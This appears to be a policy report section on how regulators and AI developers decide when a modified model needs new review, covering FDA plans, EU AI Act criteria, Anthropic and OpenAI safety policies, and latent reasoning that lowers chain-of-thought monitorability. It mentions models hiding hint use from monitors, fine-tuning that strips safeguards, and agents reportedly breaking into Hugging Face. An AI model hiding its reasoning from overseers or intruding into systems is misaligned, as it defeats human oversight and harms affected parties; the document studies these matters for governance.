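Controlled evidence on these effects is scarce. Wang and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic evaluation of monitorability in looped models. They knew of only one open model family, Ouro, that reasons well and lets researchers change the number of loops. Most other open looped models have only been pretrained, so they don't follow instructions reliably enough for such tests.

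Comparing finished models is easier but less informative. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 78.8% on monitorability across the same eight tasks when told to hide its use of the hint. Six models without loops, matched to it in size or depth, scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. These models also differ in training data, post-training and ability, which could mask the effect of looping.

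Neither study measured whether an architectural change makes a model less honest in general, less likely to refuse harmful requests or easier to attack. Models learn much of this behaviour after pretraining, so a controlled test would have to give two architectures the same pretraining and post-training, then repeat both stages with new seeds. That would cost even more than the loss comparisons that developers already find too expensive to repeat.

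## Existing rules that depend on how much a model has changed

Some regulators and developers have rules for deciding when a changed AI system needs a new review. Controlled experiments on side effects are too scarce to base such rules on, so the rules use criteria that are easier to check: whether the developer planned the change, whether the changed system passes a test, or how much computation the change took.

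### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a company that changes a medical device may have to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This would be slow for AI software, which companies often retrain, so the FDA lets them get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain:

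1. a description of the planned modifications
2. a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a change then needs no new submission if the plan lists it and the company follows the protocol exactly. The company only has to document the change in its quality records. Any other change falls under the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices and usually needs a new submission. A company that departs from its authorized plan may be breaking the law.

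According to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), modifications in a company's plan must generally stay within the device's intended use, although the FDA may accept some changes to the conditions or patients the device is for. A plan can also include changes to the kinds of input the software accepts.

### A change inside the plan and a change outside it

In an invented example, a company sells software that finds lung nodules on scans from two makes of scanner. The one modification in its plan is to retrain the model so that it also works with a third make. Under the protocol, the retrained model must find at least 90% of 500 nodules on scans from the new make and do no worse than before on the other two. The impact assessment covers the risk that retraining harms performance on the original two makes.

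If the retrained model finds 93% of the nodules and still works on the older scanners, the company can release it without a new submission. With 500 nodules, the 95% confidence interval is about 91 to 95%, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose the company also replaces the network with a transformer, and the new model finds 96%. The product is better, but the company probably needs a new submission because the plan doesn't list a new architecture. It would also need one to release a retrained model that found only 88%, because that model fails the protocol.

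The company has to say beforehand what it will change and what result would be good enough, but it never has to explain why retraining works. Committing in advance makes it harder to choose a favorable test afterwards. The company could still pass by luck if it tried repeatedly. If it retrained the model twenty times and every version truly found 88% of nodules, the best version would score almost 91% on average, assuming the versions' errors were independent. A good protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts or require new scans for each one.

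### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before these systems go on the market, they need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

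In the nodule example, the unplanned switch to a transformer would be substantial if it affected compliance with requirements such as those on accuracy or robustness. The company would have to test the new model to find out. It is less clear whether a change that only improves accuracy "affects" compliance.

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a distributor, importer or user that modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations.

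Nobody has to apply this test yet. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

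### The one-third criterion for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

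Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

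At six operations per parameter per token, if the modifier trains all of the model's N parameters on D′ new tokens, and the original training used D tokens, the criterion becomes

6ND′ > ⅓ × 6ND, or D′ > D/3

For DeepSeek-V4, that means more than 11 trillion new tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

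A modifier who reaches the threshold usually has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the modifier takes on the full duties for such models.

The original provider's later changes don't create a new model. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run and to include the provider's further development of it. If MiniMax had released its model and then converted it to sliding-window attention by further training, it would have been the same model under the guidelines. The provider must still keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess that risk. An architectural change that needs a new pretraining run does create a new model, however small the change.

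The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for full enforcement, including fines.

### What a compute threshold misses

A modification can have a large effect without any training. For example, running Ouro with extra loops lowered its monitorability score on some of Wang and colleagues' tasks, even though its weights didn't change. Because this modification used no training compute, the one-third criterion would not cover it, however well researchers confirmed the effect.

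Fine-tuning can also have large effects with little compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) mentions the "likely ease" of removing a model's safeguards this way. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4 on 10 million tokens would use about a millionth of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations has a related weakness, because it measures the computation used in training and not the capability of the resulting model. If Olmo Hybrid's 35% saving in training tokens held at larger scale, a hybrid trained with 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations would match a standard model trained at the threshold, but only the standard model's provider would face the presumption of systemic risk.

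The criterion can also apply to changes that hardly matter. If a modifier continues training with a third more compute, and this works as well as a single run with the same total compute, the reducible loss falls by only about 1.4% (assuming a scaling exponent of 0.05).

The Commission knows that training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. It can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, so a small modification that greatly changes a model's capabilities could still make the modifier a provider. But the FAQ describes the figure almost as a fixed rule and says that most fine-tuning won't reach it. A modifier who relies on the FAQ therefore has little reason to check whether a small change has large effects.

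Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that their model is not among the most advanced. They may support this with forecasts of benchmark results based on scaling analyses, and the Commission strongly advises them to include other relevant information, such as the architecture. MiniMax's experience with hybrid attention gives the Commission good reason to be careful with such forecasts.

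### Effective compute as a trigger

Anthropic's 2025 policy, a voluntary one, tried to solve the problem of algorithmic gains by counting them as extra compute. A model's effective compute is K times a baseline's if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would with K times the training compute. When the only difference is the amount of compute and a modification with compute multiplier m,

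K = (new compute / old compute) × m

Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities whenever K reached 4 relative to the last model assessed this way. If a new model used twice as much compute and its architecture had a multiplier of 2, K would be 4 and the model would need the assessment. With a multiplier of 1.5, K would be only 3. A model below the threshold needed no further testing unless six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect.

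This is a better measure than raw compute when a new architecture makes training more efficient, but it is hard to apply precisely. If the exponent is 0.05 and the reducible loss is off by 1%, a measured K of 4 could really be anywhere from 3.3 to 4.9.

Whether a change triggers an assessment also depends on the task used to measure it. If Olmo Hybrid's developers had also used 2.2 times as much compute, K would have been about 3.3 measured by loss on web text and 4.4 measured by MMLU, so only the MMLU result would have triggered an assessment. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of relevant datasets, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question.

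Effective compute also measures only performance. If a modification makes a model's reasoning harder to read without making the model more capable, K stays at 1.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer" between current models and dangerous capabilities. A year later, Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead. The company thought the risk was small because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It dropped the sixfold figure from the next version of the policy.

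### What replaced the trigger in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the fourfold trigger. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers safeguards, evaluations of capabilities and alignment, and the company's argument that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

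Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis between reports for some models. These include publicly released models that Anthropic considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for either case.

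A regular schedule can catch changes that are too small to trigger a review based on size. The condition for internal models is also broader than the old trigger, because a model could become riskier by becoming harder to oversee, without becoming more capable. But for public releases, the condition still depends on capability alone.

Anthropic makes these judgements itself, which is a weakness. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy requires external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model capable enough to automate AI research, or when a trust that helps oversee the company requests it. External reviewers may not publish proprietary details such as a model's architecture, so the public may never learn that an architectural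 change caused a new risk.

### Explanations, test results and measures of size

| Rule | What decides whether a change needs review | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Whether the plan lists the change and the company follows the protocol | Test results, after an advance assessment of impact |
| EU substantial modification (from late 2027) | Whether an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Effect on compliance, probably shown by tests |
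| EU one-third criterion | Training compute used for the modification | Size |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold effective compute or six months of other improvements | Measured performance or elapsed time |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Three to six months, or a judgement that capability or risk has risen significantly | Tests and a written argument |

None of these rules requires a developer to explain how a modification produces its effects. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest, since it required the company to explain, in a comprehensive assessment, why the tests gave the results they did. But this explanation was meant to rule out faulty tests, and a developer could give it without knowing what an architectural change does inside the model.

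The FDA's approach is the most demanding about individual changes, and it works partly because a medical device has a defined purpose. The company and the FDA can agree on what the software should do and test the finished product, so they don't have to extrapolate from a smaller model. This is much harder for a general-purpose model. A protocol would need tests for all the important capabilities, and the Commission considers it infeasible even to list precisely the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. The developer would also have to pay for a full training run before finding out whether the modified model passes.

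## Proposals to allow only changes whose effects are understood

The existing rules let developers make changes that nobody can explain, as long as the changed system passes its tests or the change is small. A stricter rule would forbid a change until researchers understood its effects. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this rule. The nearest proposals apply to whole models, training runs or fields of research, and most of them would require evidence of safety rather than an explanation.

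### The nearest proposals

The closest wording to such a proposal is in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* quotes the letter's general principle that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. A developer could gain that confidence from tests without knowing how any component works.

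Russell (2023), a computer scientist, told the US Senate that researchers do not understand how to control artificial general intelligence, and that the result could be catastrophic. He proposed measures including basic safety requirements, with removal from the market for violations. The lack of understanding was his reason for regulating, but he did not make an explanation a condition for approval.

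Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training runs and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Understanding a modification would not exempt it, because a modification with a compute multiplier of 2 lets a training run at the limit produce a model as good as an ordinary run at twice the limit. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from benign work.

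The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a less restrictive plan in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. In the plan, a consortium of countries steers developers to get most of their progress from more training compute and less from new algorithms, mainly because countries can locate and guard chips, while anyone can copy an algorithm. The plan gives new architectures and better optimizers as examples of progress that spreads easily, so it would discourage them no matter how well researchers understood them.

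Under Plan A, frontier training centres would publish their architectures and training methods, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes what happens when a country objects to something it sees: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it." Changes therefore don't need individual approval and are legal unless the countries agree to ban them.

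Latent reasoning is the usual example of something they might ban. One of the plan's authors suggests that countries in a verified slowdown could forbid it and use more compute to reach the same capability without it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for the United States from the same group, AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which companies agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. If total compute grew fourfold a year, the rate at which Plan A caps production, this loss of efficiency would offset about 20 months of growth in compute.

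### Safety cases and limits at OpenAI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise describes safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already use them.

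In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability.

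A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. Someone other than the case's author writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Researchers use ablations or resample the model's outputs to find the cause of serious misbehaviour after it occurs, but they don't look for the mechanism before making a change.

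Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until their ability "to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* followed on 30 November. Its second principle, according to NDTV Profit's summary in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), requires developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

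Of these proposals, Pachocki's comes closest to requiring understanding. But the requirement is about monitoring behaviour, and it applies only at the limit. Below it, a developer could adopt any number of unexplained changes.

### Three standards applied to three changes

A regulator who wanted the strict rule would have to define "understood". There are at least three ways to do so:

- **Known mechanism:** the developer explains what in the computation produces the effects.
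- **Measured effects:** the developer names the effects and acceptable limits in advance, then shows by testing that the change stays within them.
- **Banned list:** the developer may make any change that is not on a list of forbidden designs.

These are the likely results for QK-norm, Muon and latent reasoning:

| Change | Known mechanism | Measured effects | Banned list |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK-norm | Passes for stability, fails for long texts | Depends on whether the tests include long texts | Passes |
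| Muon | Fails | Probably passes with QK-Clip | Passes |
| Latent reasoning | Passes in part | Depends on how the tests measure monitorability | Fails if the list defines it well |

The mechanism standard would have kept Muon out of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. Researchers have no agreed explanation of why Muon helps or why attention scores grew in Kimi K2, even though the algebra of a Muon update is easy to follow. QK-norm would meet the standard for its stabilizing effect, which follows from its formula, but not for its effect on long texts, because researchers disagree about the cause.

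Researchers have a fairly good idea of why latent reasoning saves steps and how it could hide reasoning from a monitor. A regulator who required only that the mechanism be understood might approve latent reasoning and reject Muon. The rule would therefore also need to require that the understood effects be acceptable.

Under the measured-effects standard, whether a change is allowed depends on which tests are chosen. Suppose no benchmark score may fall by more than 2 points. Putting Olmo 3's combination of QK-norm and output normalization into the Llama 3 architecture lowered its score on a long-text benchmark by 3.8 points. The combination would fail if the regulator had listed that benchmark, but a developer who ran only the usual short-text tests would probably have missed the drop.

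Limits are also hard to set without knowing the mechanism behind a problem. A limit of 100 on the maximum attention score would have flagged Kimi K2's problem, and QK-Clip would have brought the model back within the limit. But the same limit would also flag Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which works normally with far higher scores.

For latent reasoning, the limit would be on monitorability. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes Pachocki's promise at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI would withhold scaling if its ability to monitor alignment degraded "beyond a certain level", but the quoted statement gives no number. If the limit were a drop of 10 points, the smaller Ouro model with eight loops would fail on three of the eight tasks in Wang and colleagues' tests, where it lost 36, 17 and 11 points. It would pass if it were never told to hide its use of the hint.

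A banned list is the easiest standard to apply, but its definitions can be too narrow or too broad. A ban on feeding the last layer's activations back as the next input would not cover looped models. A ban on running any layer twice for one token would cover them, but would allow an ordinary 192-layer model that is as deep as Ouro. Opaque serial depth, a measure from researchers at Google DeepMind, might work better because a regulator could set a maximum instead of describing a design.

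Experts also disagree about what belongs on the list. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Astra's reported architecture might be the worst development yet for AI safety, if the report was true. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning. This debate began with a news report, so a list would be hard to enforce unless developers had to disclose their designs.

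### How many harmful changes a screen lets through

Suppose developers submit 100 changes and 10 of them are harmful. The regulator's tests catch 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly reject 10% of the rest. The numbers are invented, but they show what even a fairly good screen can achieve:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Rejected | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Approved | 2 | 81 | 83 |

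Only 2 of the 83 approved changes are harmful, or 2.4%, compared with 10% of those submitted. But a model may contain many approved changes. If a developer adopts 50 of them and each has an independent 2.4% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change is

1 − (1 − 2/83)⁵⁰ ≈ 70%

More than half of the rejected changes are harmless, so the screen also discards a fair number of useful ideas.

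The tests would have to catch about 99% of harmful changes to reduce the chance of at least one harmful change among 50 from 70% to below 5%. That chance also depends heavily on how many of the submitted changes are harmful. If 1 in 100 were harmful instead of 10 in 100, the same tests would leave an 11% chance. Nobody seems to know the real share for effects such as reduced monitorability.

The calculation assumes that the approvals are independent, which they probably aren't. If a test suite has no long-text benchmark, all the changes that damage long-text performance can pass. Fifty approvals would still include 1.2 harmful changes on average, but those changes would be concentrated in fewer models. The screen also tests changes one at a time, although 50 changes form 1,225 pairs that could interact.

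Even this imperfect screen would take a lot of compute. Detecting a harm as large as the standard deviation between seeds, using a one-sided test with a 10% false-alarm rate, would take about nine runs per arm, according to the earlier formula with 1.28 in place of 1.96. Testing 100 changes against one shared baseline, on a single measure and at a single model size, would take roughly 909 runs, or about 116,000 accelerator-hours with models the size of those in the Tencent re-test.

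Risk also accumulates under the AI Futures Project's proposal, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and that risk would have to stay below a limit. The group's example is an average existential risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, this adds up to about 42%, close to the 40% total from which the group derived the limit. Over three years at the same monthly risk, the total would be 66%. Slower development therefore makes people safer only if the monthly risk falls enough to compensate, which is why the group wants companies to use the extra time for safety research.

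### The case for the rule

The strongest reason for the rule is that it would shift the burden of proof to developers. Today, someone who suspects that a modification makes models harder to oversee has to produce the evidence, often without access to the model. Developers have the weights, the code and the compute, so they can run the experiments far more easily. If developers had to pay for these experiments before adopting a change, there would probably be many more controlled comparisons.

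Waiting for harm is also a poor method if the first serious failure could be irreversible, so the AI Futures Project wants risk assessments to cover possible future failures. It notes that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours, and that its own limit for AI companies would be far looser.

A rule could also give researchers more time for safety work and, by making architecture changes less frequent, keep that work useful for longer. Many findings about a model's internals depend on its architecture, and a probe trained on one model may not work on the next. One of Plan A's authors notes that safety research from before the transformer would have been largely wasted once developers switched to it.

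This argument becomes more important as AI systems do more of the research. Agents like Karpathy's can find useful changes faster than anyone can explain them, and without a rule requiring explanations, developers have little reason to look for them. But the same agents could run many of the experiments needed to explain the changes, so the rule might slow development less than it first appears.

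OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can accept some delay. In August it held back its largest planned training run while it ran smaller ones to test behaviour and safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a required safety review before a model moves to each new stage, and says the requirements slow its releases. But an internal review can miss problems. OpenAI resumed its paused frontier training on 1 October. Three weeks later, Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system.

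### Poorly understood baselines and safer changes

A rule that allowed only changes whose effects are understood would, if adopted now, keep the components that developers happened to adopt first, whether or not anyone understands them, and delay possible replacements. Shazeer could not explain why gated layers worked, and the original explanation of batch normalization did badly when researchers tested it. If developers had been required since 2015 to understand why a change works before adopting it, the standard transformer might look quite different today.

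Supporters can answer that existing components have a track record, which is some evidence even without an explanation. This argument is reasonable for models about as capable as today's but weaker for much more capable ones, where a familiar component could have new effects. A safety case for each training run handles this problem better than a rule about changes, because the developer has to defend the whole run, including the parts that stayed the same.

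The rule could also block changes that make models safer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes written chains of thought as a method that developers adopted purely to make models more capable and that happened to help people oversee them. Developers got this benefit without anyone having to predict it. The rule would apply to repairs too. Kimi K2's developers could limit the growth of attention scores before anyone had explained that growth, but under a mechanism standard they might have had to leave the problem unfixed.

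If safety improvements were exempt, every developer would want to use the exemption, and someone would have to judge their claims, which can be hard. SoLU, for example, made individual neurons easier to interpret but seems to have made some other features harder to find. The AI Futures Project's risk limit needs no separate exemption, because it rewards a company for switching to a safer but less efficient design, which lowers the company's estimated risk. This works only if the assessors can tell which design is safer, so the regulator still needs much of the understanding that the strict rule would require of developers.

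### Data and scale

A rule limited to architectures and training algorithms would not cover training data, which may be the larger source of progress. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data raised benchmark scores more than changes to the model recipe did. A developer could follow the rule and still produce a very different model by changing its training data.

A rule could also cover data, and OpenAI's guidelines call for reviews of training datasets and reinforcement learning environments. But far more changes would then need an explanation. A new dataset contains billions of examples, and nobody can explain how each one affects the model, so in practice the rule would have to rely on measured effects.

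Scaling is a harder problem, because making a model bigger is itself a change whose effects nobody understands in advance. According to Pachocki, the loss of OpenAI's models on its main evaluation set fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, the average probability of the right token rose only from about 40% to 47%. Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which loss, and does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

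Scaling up a model can also make it harder to oversee, even if its design stays the same. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without writing down their reasoning. If so, a ban on latent reasoning would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it. The critique *Plan A by AI 2040* describes the risk of letting compute keep growing, as Plan A would, as quite uncertain.

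Plan A's supporters can partly answer this objection. They favour compute mainly because governments can count and guard chips, not because they think larger models are well understood. Developers can also increase scale in small steps, test after each one, and predict a familiar design's loss fairly well. They still can't predict what new abilities a lower loss will bring, but testing gives them a chance to notice those abilities before going further.

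Pachocki's limits would cover scaling and new pretraining algorithms, since both lower the loss, but would miss improvements made after pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, are almost level on OpenAI's graph because most of the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. A limit based on pretraining loss alone would therefore not have restricted any of the shift to reasoning models. Different tokenizers and datasets also make losses hard to compare between companies. Pachocki acknowledges both problems and wants to use other measurements as well.

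### Slow regulators and determined companies

A regulator with too few experts could take months over a change that a developer tested in days, and the delay would probably hurt small companies most. The AI Futures Project worries about slowness too, and it also expects AI companies to press assessors to call their models safe. It warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, and it thinks a badly run safety-case system could displace rules that are harder to game.

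Clear numerical limits are less open to such abuse, but they can still fail to serve their purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this "governance misspecification", which can happen when lawmakers rely on proxies because they are easy to measure. For example, a limit on loops per token could lead developers to hide the same amount of reasoning in more layers.

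If only some companies follow a strict rule, the others gain an advantage. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. thezvi is unsure whether OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases would be enough, but thinks they would be far better than present practice if the company followed them fully.

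An international ban also increases the reward for cheating. One of Plan A's authors cites a median estimate that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If the banned design were ten times as efficient as the permitted ones, that project could do as much with its 0.5% as others could with 5%. A ban could still be justified, but countries would have to weigh its safety benefit against the advantage it gives to anyone who secretly uses the banned design.

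Some proposals limit compute instead of judging individual changes. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute that companies spend on research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs. A regulator could enforce these rules without understanding architectural changes such as QK-norm. But unless the cap exempted them, it would also limit the ablations and repeated runs that researchers need to understand a change. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving a share of each company's compute, perhaps 25%, for safety research whose results the company must publish. Experiments on the side effects of new architectures would be a good use of this share, although companies would be reluctant to publish the designs they had tested.
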